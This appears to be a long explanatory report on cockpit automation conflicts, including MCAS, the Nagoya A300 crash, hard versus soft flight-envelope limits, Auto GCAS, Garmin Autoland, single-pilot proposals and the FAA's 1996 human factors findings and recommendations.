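The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at a high angle, and worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. MCAS repeatedly activated when it should not have on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

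One activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots had three ways to resist, and each worked differently.

- **Pulling back on the control column** did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, this movement interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing bypassed the interruption for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. In its letter about Nagoya, the NTSB had listed column switches of this kind among the safeguards on Boeing and Douglas aircraft.
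- **The electric trim switches on the control wheel** stopped MCAS and could move the stabilizer back. But five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could activate again, with another 2.5 degrees available.
- **Two cutout switches on the center pedestal** stopped it for good, but they also turned off the pilots' electric trim. To move the stabilizer, the crew then had to turn a wheel by hand, which became very hard at high speed.

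The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation, not to the total. If a pilot trimmed back by only 2 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be half a degree further nose-down after every cycle. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft roughly in balance. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back in shorter bursts, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

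The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer then tried the manual wheel and said it was not working. The recorded data suggest that the crew turned the electric trim back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for the last time. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to activate only once per event and to move the stabilizer no further than a pilot could counter with the column alone.

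### The anatomy of a conflict

In all these cases the automation's input lasted longer than the pilot's, or acted on something more powerful. A simple model shows why this matters at Nagoya. Let *S* be how far the stabilizer has moved nose-up from its balanced position, and *E* how far the pilot has moved the elevators nose-down to compensate. Ignoring changes in speed and thrust, the net nose-up moment is

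*M* = *bS* − *aE*,

where *b* and *a* are the effects of one degree of each surface. The pilot can keep *M* at zero by holding *E* = (*b*/*a*)*S*. Since *b* is larger than *a*, each further degree of stabilizer takes more than a degree of elevator to cancel. The A300's elevators could move only about 15 degrees nose-down. Once they reach that limit, *M* grows however hard the pilot pushes.

Until then, the flight path can look almost normal. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control could mask a fault in this way, but at Nagoya the first officer's own correction hid from both pilots how far the stabilizer had moved.

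On the MAX, the pilots' elevators and the automation's stabilizer opposed each other in the same way, but with the directions reversed. On Scandinavian 751, the captain and the autothrottle moved the same lever. The captain corrected it once and let go, while the autothrottle kept adjusting it toward its target.

A second common feature is that the pilots got no signal of the disagreement. The A300's display correctly showed go-around mode, and the captain read it out, but the display did not show that the elevators and the stabilizer were moving against each other. This would not have been hard to detect, since Airbus's modification did so using the force on the control wheel.

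Finally, the most natural way to override the automation did not stop it from working toward its target. Pushing the wheel on the A300 gave the pilot control of the elevators but left the climb command in place, and pulling back a thrust lever on the MD-81 left the thrust target unchanged. On the MAX, using the trim switches reset MCAS, so it could activate again. Each aircraft also had a control that would have ended the automatic commands, but the crew had to realize that they needed it. On the A300 and the MAX, they also had to move the stabilizer back afterward.

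The table compares the three cases with Billings's corollaries. The A300-600 and the MD-81 were in service before he published the corollaries in 1991, so only the MAX's designers could have used them from the start.

| Corollary | Nagoya | Scandinavian 751 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots are involved | Met | Met | Met |
| Pilots are informed | Violated: no alert for stabilizer movement | Violated: no warning light for ATR | Violated: no indication that MCAS was active |
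| Pilots can monitor the automation | Partly met: mode visible, trim easy to miss | Partly met: small display changes | Partly met: trim wheel moved, cause unclear |
| Automation is predictable | Violated: force disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not this one | Violated: airline unaware of the function | Violated: pulling back no longer stopped the trim |
| Automation monitors pilots | Violated: no response to a long push against the autopilot | Violated: no response to the retarded lever | Violated: no response to repeated opposite trim |
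| Each side knows the other's intent | Violated: autopilot climbing, crew landing | Violated: automation adding thrust, captain reducing it | Violated: MCAS lowering the nose, crew raising it |

The cases in the first row are a problem for Billings's rule that designers who have to compromise should keep the human in the loop. These pilots were already in the loop, with their hands on the controls, but without information about what the automation was doing, they were not in command. At Nagoya, the first officer's involvement made things worse, because his pushing against the autopilot made it trim further.

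### Did the crews misuse sound systems?

One can also read these accidents as failures to operate working equipment. The Nagoya captain recognized go-around mode within seconds, and either pilot could have disconnected the autopilots with a button on the control wheel. Since 1991, the operating manual had included a caution that opposing the autopilot in this mode could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reported that the investigators blamed the crew and its training as well as the design.

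The official findings partly support this view. Seven of the twelve causes the commission listed concern what the crew did or failed to understand, including poor coordination and the captain's delay in taking over. The first officer did not tell the captain how hard the wheel was to push. The crew also had almost a minute between disconnecting the autopilots and the crash, and holding down the trim switch early in that time might well have saved the aircraft.

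But the commission also found that design contributed to the accidental use of the go lever, and that an unclear manual contributed to the crew's poor understanding. The manual described the override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally, and told pilots not to override one that was working normally, but it gave no criterion for telling the two apart. A pilot whose aircraft will not descend might reasonably suspect a malfunction and push against the autopilot. The NTSB seems to have found the manual clearer, since it reported the instruction against overriding without mentioning a contradiction.

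Training had not reliably filled the gap. China Airlines had used the Moscow incident in its training, but that was before either pilot was assigned to the A300-600R. The first officer's simulator record has a mark beside an exercise on autopilot misuse during a go-around, though the commission could not find out how he had carried it out. The captain's checklist did not include the exercise.

The strongest evidence against blaming the crew alone is that other crews had made the same mistake at least three times before. Other manufacturers had also shown that this conflict between pilot and autopilot was avoidable. According to the NTSB, autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners would disconnect in response to various pilot inputs, at any altitude and in any mode. The NTSB thought that either such a disconnect or an alert for stabilizer movement would probably have prevented the Nagoya accident.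 Either one would have helped the crew even if they had misunderstood the situation in the same way.

In the Scandinavian case, the contrary reading applies better to the airline than to the pilots. The manufacturer's manuals described ATR, and the board held that the airline should have found it there and trained its pilots on it. But one of the descriptions was under a heading about noise abatement, a procedure the airline did not use. The FAA had approved the function without foreseeing that a surge could trigger it, and the pilots had no simulator training in handling surges. ATR was only a contributing factor, and the board's main finding was that the airline's procedures had not ensured that the ice was removed.

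The MAX accidents are harder to judge. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and reached their destination, although they had the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the warnings issued after the first crash, but they left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the resulting speed made the manual wheel harder to turn. American and French investigators later complained that the final Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance. Still, the procedure was weak protection against a system that could reactivate every few seconds, since only one of the three crews completed it.

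Disconnecting the automation whenever a pilot opposes it would prevent these conflicts, and certification rules now address autopilot override, but pilots can also override automation by accident. When an Eastern L-1011 descended into the Everglades in 1972, investigators thought that a pilot had probably bumped the control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold, which took only a light force, without noticing. The disconnect therefore needs a threshold high enough to exclude accidental pressure, and a warning that pilots will notice. The A300 had a loud disconnect warning, but at Nagoya it did not sound until the first officer pressed the disconnect button. By then the stabilizer had been near its limit for 12 seconds.

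## Should automation ever be able to overrule the pilot?

A rule that automation should always give way to the pilot, which the conflicts at Nagoya and on the 737 MAX suggest, assumes that the pilot is conscious, understands the situation and wants to land safely. In March 2015 the copilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet and flew into a French mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The aircraft's computers would have stopped him from stalling it but had no function to stop him from flying it into the ground.

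### Hard and soft limits near the stall

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The airflow then separates from the wing and lift drops. Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft have a hard limit below the stall angle, and the pilot cannot exceed that limit while the system is working normally. The Boeing 777 and 787, also fly-by-wire, have a soft limit, which the pilot can exceed by pulling harder.

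On an A320, pulling the sidestick back normally commands a tighter upward curve in the flight path. Above a certain angle of attack, α<sub>prot</sub>, the stick's position sets the angle of attack instead. If *s* is how far back the stick is, from 0 at neutral to 1 at the stop, the computers aim for roughly

α = α<sub>prot</sub> + *s*(α<sub>max</sub> − α<sub>prot</sub>),

where α<sub>max</sub> is a little below the stall.

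Suppose an aircraft is descending toward a ridge in cloud when the terrain alarm sounds, and the pilot pulls the stick fully back. As an illustration, let α<sub>prot</sub> be 14 degrees, α<sub>max</sub> 17 and the stall angle 19. On the Airbus, the angle of attack rises to 17 degrees and stays there while the pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers also command full thrust. The pilot gets close to the steepest climb available without having to judge the stall angle.

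On the Boeing, the column grows heavier as the aircraft slows below its minimum maneuvering speed, and the pilot cannot trim the force away. In most modes the autothrottle adds thrust. Just before the stall, the column shakes. A skilled pilot eases off and holds the aircraft where the shaking begins, which gives nearly the same climb. But a frightened pilot who keeps pulling can pass 19 degrees, stall and sink toward the ridge.

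This favors the hard limit, but suppose the computers accept a reading that is 6 degrees too high. When the true angle is 11 degrees, they calculate 17 and stop the nose from rising further, although the wing is still 8 degrees from stalling. The Boeing pilot's column needlessly becomes heavy and shakes, but the pilot can still pull it back.

Airbus aircraft compare three angle-of-attack sensors to guard against this, and the comparison usually works. It failed on a Qantas A330 in October 2008, when one data unit sent brief false spikes and the flight computers acted on them. The aircraft twice pitched nose-down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

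### What Billings thought

Billings preferred soft limits. He advised designers against removing a pilot's authority to exceed normal operating limits without "truly compelling reasons". He argued that a hard limit puts the designer in ultimate command while the pilot remains responsible, and that a pilot facing a very serious failure might need everything the structure and engines could provide, or even more.

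Billings traced the dispute to fighter aircraft. The American F-16 had hard limits, which preserved good handling up to those limits. The Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let pilots go further, although handling gradually got worse as they did. Billings quoted the MiG design bureau's chief test pilot, who admitted that an air force might not prefer this approach but said it let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative. Among airliners, the MD-11 took the softer approach, letting pilots override the limits on angle of attack and thrust by applying extra force.

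His evidence was weaker than his argument. He cited a wide-body crew who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, but the A320 would have allowed that turn because its hard limit on bank is 67 degrees. He also wrote that pilots had exceeded legal limits in several emergencies and had nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage, and that hard limits would have made these maneuvers impossible. The China Airlines 747 that dived over the Pacific reached about 5 *g* (five times normal gravity) in its recovery, while the A320's computers allow 2.5 *g*. An Airbus engineer could reply that limits on bank and pitch might well have prevented the dive.

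Billings admitted that these emergencies were too rare to settle the matter with data. His argument is also stronger for structural limits than for the stall. A wing gives less lift beyond the stall, so a pilot almost never gains by going there. Structural limits, however, include a deliberate margin. Certification rules require an airliner to withstand 2.5 *g* without lasting damage and 3.75 *g* without breaking, so a pilot might reasonably accept bending the wing to avoid hitting a mountain.

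Billings did not think automation must always obey the pilot. He wanted it never to stall the aircraft or fly it into the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then". He expected designers to propose more predefined situations in which automation could take command, starting with terrain, traffic and wind shear. But he called some engine controllers of his time "potentially insubordinate" because they cut an overspeeding engine to idle without checking whether any other engine was running.

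### US Airways 1549

An Airbus hard limit had a measurable downside on January 15, 2009, when a US Airways A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost thrust in both engines. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

The NTSB's 2010 report found that the aircraft had slowed enough to enter the protected range in the last 150 feet. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick to the stop to flare, raising the nose to soften the touchdown. By the simple rule above, he should have got α<sub>max</sub>, 17.5 degrees for that weight and flap setting, but the aircraft touched the water at between 13 and 14 degrees. A damping function in the control law, meant to prevent slow swings in speed and height, had weakened his command. The aircraft hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet per second, several times the rate engineers had assumed when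 they certified it for ditching, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage.

The investigators attributed the hard touchdown largely to the captain's low airspeed, which they blamed partly on workload and stress. They noted that the limits let him pull fully back without risking a stall, and they did not conclude that he would have done better without the protection. We cannot say how much softer the landing would have been with the missing few degrees. But pilots accept a hard limit on the understanding that full back stick gives the most the aircraft can do, and here it gave less. The NTSB asked for pilots to learn about this effect in training, but did not ask Airbus to remove the limit.

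### A fighter that pulls up by itself

A hard limit only restricts what the pilot can command, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA to stop pilots from flying sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

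The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 *g*. Its developers required it first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and only third to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

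The developers met the second requirement by making the system act very late. Suppose an F-16 is descending at 600 feet per second and needs 2,000 feet to pull out. An alert pilot who wants a two-second margin will start to pull up at 3,200 feet, but Auto GCAS can wait until just above 2,000. If the aircraft gets that low without pulling up, the pilot has probably lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to see the ground. Waiting therefore keeps the system out of the pilot's way and makes it more likely that the pilot needs help when the system does act.

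Air Combat Command reported that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. If the pull-ups were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 3/1,670, or 1 in 560. That is good for a system used as a last resort, but it would be poor for one that flew the aircraft all day.

Auto GCAS also has a good service record. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, reported that it had saved nine F-16s and ten pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is undated but later, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. One of those pilots, from an allied country, had lost consciousness during a training maneuver.

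Claims about accidents that did not happen are usually hard to check, but these are more credible than most because the system acts when almost no time remains for the pilot to recover alone. However, the claims come from the developers and the Air Force, and they don't include a count of unwanted pull-ups in service. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes is an estimate, not a measured result.

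Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, and it returns control to the pilot after the recovery. Engineers have proposed similar last-moment monitors, called runtime assurance, for controllers that learned their behavior from data.

### Garmin Autoland and its first emergency

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it with one button, and it picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Garmin was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing in South Dakota. Autoland was first certified in 2020, and AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) counted more than 2,000 airplanes with the system.

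Autoland lacks some abilities that a pilot would consider basic. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* warns that it does not check for notices of closed runways, see and avoid other traffic, or change its route when a controller asks. It also cannot abandon a landing and go around. Regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require for airliners' automatic landing systems because they assumed nobody aboard could fly. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that the system was for a "post-catastrophic" event, in which the chances of survival were already low.

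Autoland's first emergency use did not fit this assumption. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and that the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious and could have taken over, but they chose to leave Autoland on and monitor it because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. It landed them safely near Denver.

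The official account is much shorter. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system had been activated, according to *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025). The agency also confirmed that it was investigating. According to its overview of Autoland, after an emergency descent the system should check whether the pilot responds and take over only if there is no input. The operator's statement does not mention this check, so it is unclear how the takeover began. The pilots may have missed the check or deliberately not responded.

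Meanwhile, Autoland falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. One of the pilots said on the emergency frequency that they could not use any other, and someone replied that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to switch. The crew had to leave everything to the system or take back everything, so they could not handle the radio while it flew. By Billings's standards, they had authority over the aircraft but were poorly placed to manage it.

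The good outcome does not show that leaving Autoland on was safer than flying by hand. The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the captain had emergency authority to deviate from the manual. If the landing had gone wrong, investigators would probably have blamed the pilots, even though the manual left out Autoland's inability to go around. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

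There is still a serious argument for Garmin's approach. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it removes the chance of errors between human and machine. Engine controllers that manage fuel flow without the pilot are a successful example. But she was describing cases where the pilot has no role, and the King Air had two capable pilots, so the problems of sharing control returned.

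### Can a machine replace the second pilot?

In a two-pilot cockpit, either pilot can notice when the other makes a mistake or falls ill, and take over. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps. EASA currently requires two pilots at the controls of all jets in commercial service and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

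EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centers to study whether the change could be as safe as present practice. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments, and found three main problems:

- **Noticing that a pilot is ill.** In one simulation study, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to detect incapacitation. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less accurate, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired. A human colleague can notice sweating or an illogical action, and can ask a question. Software that looks for odd inputs has little to go on in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time.
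- **Catching mistakes.** One pilot flying alone in the simulator chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion. The error stood until the other pilot came back and they went through the decision together. A computer can check predictable tasks, but the researchers knew of no system that could check all of a pilot's decisions.
- **Waking the other pilot.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after sleep. The experimental procedure kept the waking pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found it hard to follow. Several called it unrealistic.

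Some results were more favorable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, but the proposed periods last two hours or more. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their new support systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

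The study therefore shows that the case for one pilot is unproven, not that one pilot is unsafe or that no future machine could do the monitoring. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, went further and argued that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs and the manufacturers' sales are both at stake. EASA has left the question open and may reconsider if a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and performance first proves its benefit on flights with two pilots.

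This result fits Wiener and Curry's distinction between automating control and automating monitoring. Autopilots have flown airliners in cruise for decades. It is harder to build a machine that can detect when a quiet pilot is in trouble, and it would need that ability to take over at the right time.

### When a takeover is acceptable

A simple comparison of risks explains why the same system can be right for one cockpit and wrong for another. Let *q* be the share of takeovers in which the danger is real. If the pilot keeps control, let the chance of a crash be *a* when the danger is real and *b* when the alarm is false. Let *m* be the average chance of a crash if the automation takes control. The takeover reduces risk on average if

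*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *m*.

Suppose Autoland crashed once in 100 uses. If the only pilot were unconscious, *a* would be close to 1 and the system would save nearly everyone. But if a healthy crew had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, giving Autoland control would make a crash 100 times more likely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Garmin's safety case does not apply when the pilots are capable.

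**A narrow purpose** limits the automation to dangers in which *a* is high, and lets engineers test it thoroughly enough to keep *m* low. Auto GCAS, for example, only has to avoid the ground. **Late action** raises *q*, because a pilot who was going to respond would normally have done so already. MCAS lacked this protection because a false reading from a single sensor could activate it when the aircraft was far from a stall.

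The automation also needs **a clear hand-back**, so that pilots know when they have control and what state the aircraft is in. Auto GCAS returns an aircraft that is upright and climbing. Nagoya shows the danger of a poor hand-back, because the autopilot left the first officer with a stabilizer near its limit. During a longer takeover like Autoland's, pilots should be able to take back one task, such as the radio, without taking back the rest.

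Finally, the pilot should have **a way out**, to limit the harm when the automation is wrong. Airbus's hard limits are the weakest on this point. A crew can escape them by switching off some of the computers, but has little time to work that out when the nose is dropping. Hard limits are still defensible near the stall, where a pilot has almost nothing to gain by going further. For structural limits, Billings's soft approach seems better because requiring extra force would make them hard to exceed by accident while still leaving the choice to the pilot.

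An automatic pull-up with an override switch would not have stopped the Germanwings copilot for long, because he could have switched it off. Without the switch, however, a faulty terrain map could keep an honest crew from landing. Automation with an override can protect against a pilot's lapses and incapacity, but it does little against a pilot who intends to crash. The Germanwings copilot could act because he was alone in the cockpit, and flying cruise with one pilot would make that normal for hours at a time.

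## What did the FAA's 1996 human factors team find?

After the Nagoya crash in 1994, the FAA formed a team to find out whether pilots were having trouble with a few particular designs or with automated cockpits in general. Its members specialized in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work with equipment. The team concluded in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) that the whole modern fleet had similar weaknesses, whichever company built or flew the aircraft.

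Kathy Abbott of NASA led the team with two FAA engineers, Steve Slotte and Don Stimson. The Joint Aviation Authorities, through which European regulators coordinated their rules, sent test pilots and a human factors specialist. The team also had three academic advisers. Robert Helmreich studied how crews work together, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods had studied how pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in. The team's charter was to examine the design, training and operation of the systems that pilots use to control the flight path, and to consider which rules to change. It covered the main Boeing, Airbus and McDonnell Douglas airliners of the time, and two Fokker jets.

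### What the evidence could show

The team had no time for new experiments. It read accident reports, published research and the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and it met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions. An appendix lists 24 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 1996. In Flight International, Learmount counted 13 involving Airbus aircraft, six involving Boeings and three involving McDonnell Douglas aircraft. The team chose the events as examples and did not compare them with the number of flights each type had made, so these counts do not show that Airbus aircraft were more dangerous.

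The pilots' reports have a similar limit, since pilots report only what they notice and choose to describe. The interviews may also have steered people toward reporting problems. For example, the team asked airlines whether their crews had experienced surprises or mode confusion. Such evidence can show that a problem exists and how it arises, especially when experienced crews at different airlines describe the same confusion. It cannot show how common the problem is, or whether automation causes more accidents than it prevents.

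The team accepted that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. Like Billings, it worried that growing traffic would bring more crashes. The worldwide accident rate had stayed at 2 to 3 per million departures for 20 years, while departures had nearly doubled to more than 15 million a year.

The team pointed out that most accidents have precursors, in reply to people in the industry who often argued that a design feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. The A320 is a good example. Its pilots could set a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, and the two settings looked similar on the control panel. In 1988 an A320 almost landed three miles short of Gatwick because it was in vertical speed mode when the crew wanted a 3-degree path. In 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees,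 but the crew caught the error. In 1992 an Air Inter crew approaching Strasbourg apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and crashed. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree path is a descent of about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft was descending almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

But precursors are easier to recognize after an accident. Pilots may make some errors for decades without hurting anyone, and the team had no method for telling which would eventually kill people. It asked the FAA and industry to develop better measures, and admitted this would be hard.

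### Trouble managing the automation

Airlines and pilots' groups told the team about automation surprises at every meeting. Vertical navigation modes gave pilots the most difficulty. In these modes, the flight management system calculates a descent that meets the route's altitude and speed restrictions, and the autopilot follows it. But if the speed strayed too far from its target, some Boeing systems stopped following the calculated path and held the speed instead, so the aircraft would probably miss its next altitude restriction. The only change on the display was from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD".

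Some airlines taught little about these modes and left pilots to learn them on scheduled flights. According to Learmount, Abbott said that pilots mostly learned to handle automation on the job and needed about a year to become competent. One school of thought on training held that pilots could follow fixed steps without understanding the system. The team supported standard procedures but also wanted pilots to learn the principles behind them. Otherwise, pilots would form their own explanations from what they saw the automation do, and some of these explanations would be wrong.

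Pilots also disagreed about when to use automation. Traditionally, they responded to trouble by switching it off and flying by hand, and designers and regulators still assumed they would. The team found crews turning automation on instead. In March 1995, a Tarom A310 took off from Bucharest in heavy snow. The right throttle jammed at takeoff thrust while the left slowly moved back to idle, and the uneven thrust rolled the aircraft to the left. The crew tried to recover by engaging the autopilot, but the bank reached about 170 degrees and the aircraft crashed.

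The team suspected that some pilots had lost confidence in their own flying and overestimated what the automation could do. Some autopilots would let an aircraft slow below the speed at which the stall warning sounds. In June 1994 Airbus lost an A330 on a test flight at Toulouse during a simulated engine failure. The autopilot had unexpectedly entered the mode that captures a selected altitude, and in that mode it had no limit on how far it could raise the nose.

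Airlines were divided over mixed flying, in which, for example, a pilot steers by hand while the autothrottle controls the engines. Some encouraged it to maintain manual skills with less work, and others discouraged it. One danger is that pilots may not know what is controlling the aircraft. In September 1993, an Air France crew landing a 747-400 at Tahiti had disconnected the autopilot but not the autothrottle. At the point for abandoning the approach, the flight management system commanded a go-around and the autothrottle added power. The crew pulled the thrust levers back to idle and held them there, but two seconds before touchdown one lever moved almost fully forward. This kept the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift after landing, from deploying automatically. The crew did not extend them by hand, and the aircraft ran off the side of the runway. The team still accepted mixed flying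 if it fitted the manufacturer's design and airlines taught pilots its limits.

A Boeing study had found that better adherence to procedures by the pilot flying could have prevented more accidents than any other measure it examined. The team objected that the study did not examine why pilots had departed from procedures, or count the accidents that pilots had prevented by departing from them. Billings had made no similar comparison of accidents caused and prevented when he argued for keeping pilots in command.

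### Losing track of the aircraft

The team also found problems with situation awareness, by which it meant pilots' understanding of the present and future state of the aircraft and its systems. It heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft it studied. Pilots learn the current mode from abbreviations, usually on the main flight display, but with the autopilot on they are often looking elsewhere when the mode changes. Many changes occur without any pilot action at that moment. On some aircraft, the button for a mode lit up when pressed, even if the mode had not engaged.

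The team also found too many modes. Pilots could choose among about five just to descend. None of the airlines that discussed this with the team needed them all, but each had been wanted by at least one airline. One suggestion was to stop displaying brief transitional modes, such as altitude capture. The team disagreed, and an incident on its list suggests why. In June 1994, a Britannia 757 entered altitude capture shortly after leaving Manchester. The autothrottle reduced power while the flight director displayed a command to raise the nose, and the aircraft slowed toward its minimum safe climb speed before the crew pushed the nose down.

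Autopilots could also hide a failure, as Bainbridge had warned. In 1991 a faulty autopilot let an Evergreen 747 roll so slowly that the crew could not feel it, and they could see nothing outside. They noticed only when the navigation system's failure lights came on, and by then the bank was more than 90 degrees.

Sarter and Woods's research suggested that when the automation did something unexpected, pilots usually noticed from the aircraft's movement, even though the displays already contained the information. The team therefore wanted better feedback to make systems more observable, but found little good data on what feedback pilots need. On the A320, for instance, the thrust levers do not move when the automation changes thrust, and neither pilot can feel the other's sidestick inputs. The team could not determine whether Airbus's visual cues adequately replaced that missing feedback.

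Pilots also lost track of terrain. In December 1995 an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The team wrote that the crew had entered a beacon they had already passed, so the autopilot turned the plane back toward it, and their corrections then put them on course for the mountain. Learmount reported a further cause that emerged after the team had finished. The flight management system used different names for beacons than the pilots' charts did, and it had matched the crew's entry to a beacon far off their route. The new evidence strengthened the argument about poor interfaces but also showed that some of the team's case summaries were provisional.

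### A diagnosis of the whole system

Pilots with thousands of hours on an aircraft type were still asking what the automation was doing, so the team did not think training alone could be enough. It treated cockpit problems as symptoms of weaknesses in communication, in design and certification processes, in criteria, in knowledge, and in the understanding of culture.

Communication was poor even among companies that wanted the same information. Airlines said manufacturers often told them that a problem was unique to their airline, while manufacturers said airlines sent them too little data. Major US airlines had planned to start exchanging safety data in January 1996, but legal worries stopped them. Air traffic controllers also caused problems by changing runways late, which left crews reprogramming their computers close to the ground.

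Manufacturers often brought in human factors specialists only after engineers had decided what a system would do. Regulators mainly assessed the cockpit as a whole during flight tests, when changes were expensive, and sometimes accepted a new procedure instead of a better design. The FAA's design rules addressed pilots' workload but included little about the errors a design might encourage, and its rule on cockpit warnings covered lights but not sounds.

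Some of the knowledge had not reached designers. Billings had published his principles in 1991, but none of the five manufacturers the team visited gave its designers a comprehensive written set of human-centered principles. Two wrote one after the visits. Culture also mattered. In one survey, 32 to 84 percent of pilots, depending on national culture, thought their airline expected them always to use automation.

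The FAA team wrote that it was "relatively easy to get agreement that automation should be human-centered" but much harder to agree on how to achieve it. For example, manufacturers all accepted that the crew was ultimately responsible for safety, but they had different philosophies of automation.

The team argued that fixing one problem in isolation would not fundamentally improve safety and might even reduce it. That may be true of the overall accident rate, but a single fix can prevent a particular accident. Airbus's second autopilot modification, for example, might have prevented the Nagoya accident.

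### The recommendations

The team made 51 recommendations under eight headings:

| Heading | Number | Main requests |
|---|---:|---|
| Measuring safety | 3 | Track precursors and investigate why people make errors |
| Managing automation | 5 | Explain automation philosophies to pilots and review all autopilots |
| Situation awareness | 9 | Teach mode hazards, standardize controls and improve terrain awareness |
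| Communication and coordination | 10 | Share incident data and fix unsuitable air traffic procedures |
| Processes | 3 | Write principles for designers and review human performance in certification |
| Criteria and standards | 4 | Check designs for likely errors and update the autopilot rule |
| Knowledge and skills | 13 | Add human factors specialists and improve training |
| Culture and language | 4 | Study cultural effects and simplify cockpit English |

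The team wanted an industry group to write guiding principles for human-centered cockpits. Designers would identify pilots' mental tasks as well as their physical ones, and allow for the range of ways pilots behave. They would ask for pilots' opinions but also watch suitable pilots work through structured scenarios. Regulators would review human performance from the early stages of a design, and again when another company modified the cockpit. They would not accept a feature just because they had approved it before.

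The team looked into autopilot hazards but lacked the resources for a thorough study. It asked the FAA to check whether each airliner's autopilot could slow the aircraft dangerously, pitch or bank it too far, or let it drift off its path. The results could lead to design changes, operating limits, or better manuals and training.

**Evaluation for design-induced error.** Certification already included a detailed workload analysis, and the team wanted it to examine the errors a design makes likely, and their consequences, just as seriously. On the A320, evaluators might ask what would happen if a pilot entered an angle while the system was in vertical speed mode, and how much height the aircraft would lose before anyone noticed.

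This confusion had come up before the A320 was certified, but officials believed that other displays and the crew's monitoring would catch the mistake. Evaluators therefore have to identify likely errors and test whether pilots will notice them. The team acknowledged that existing methods might be inadequate. It was more concerned with the harm from errors than with the errors themselves, because a system that ruled out every human error would lose the flexibility that makes people useful.

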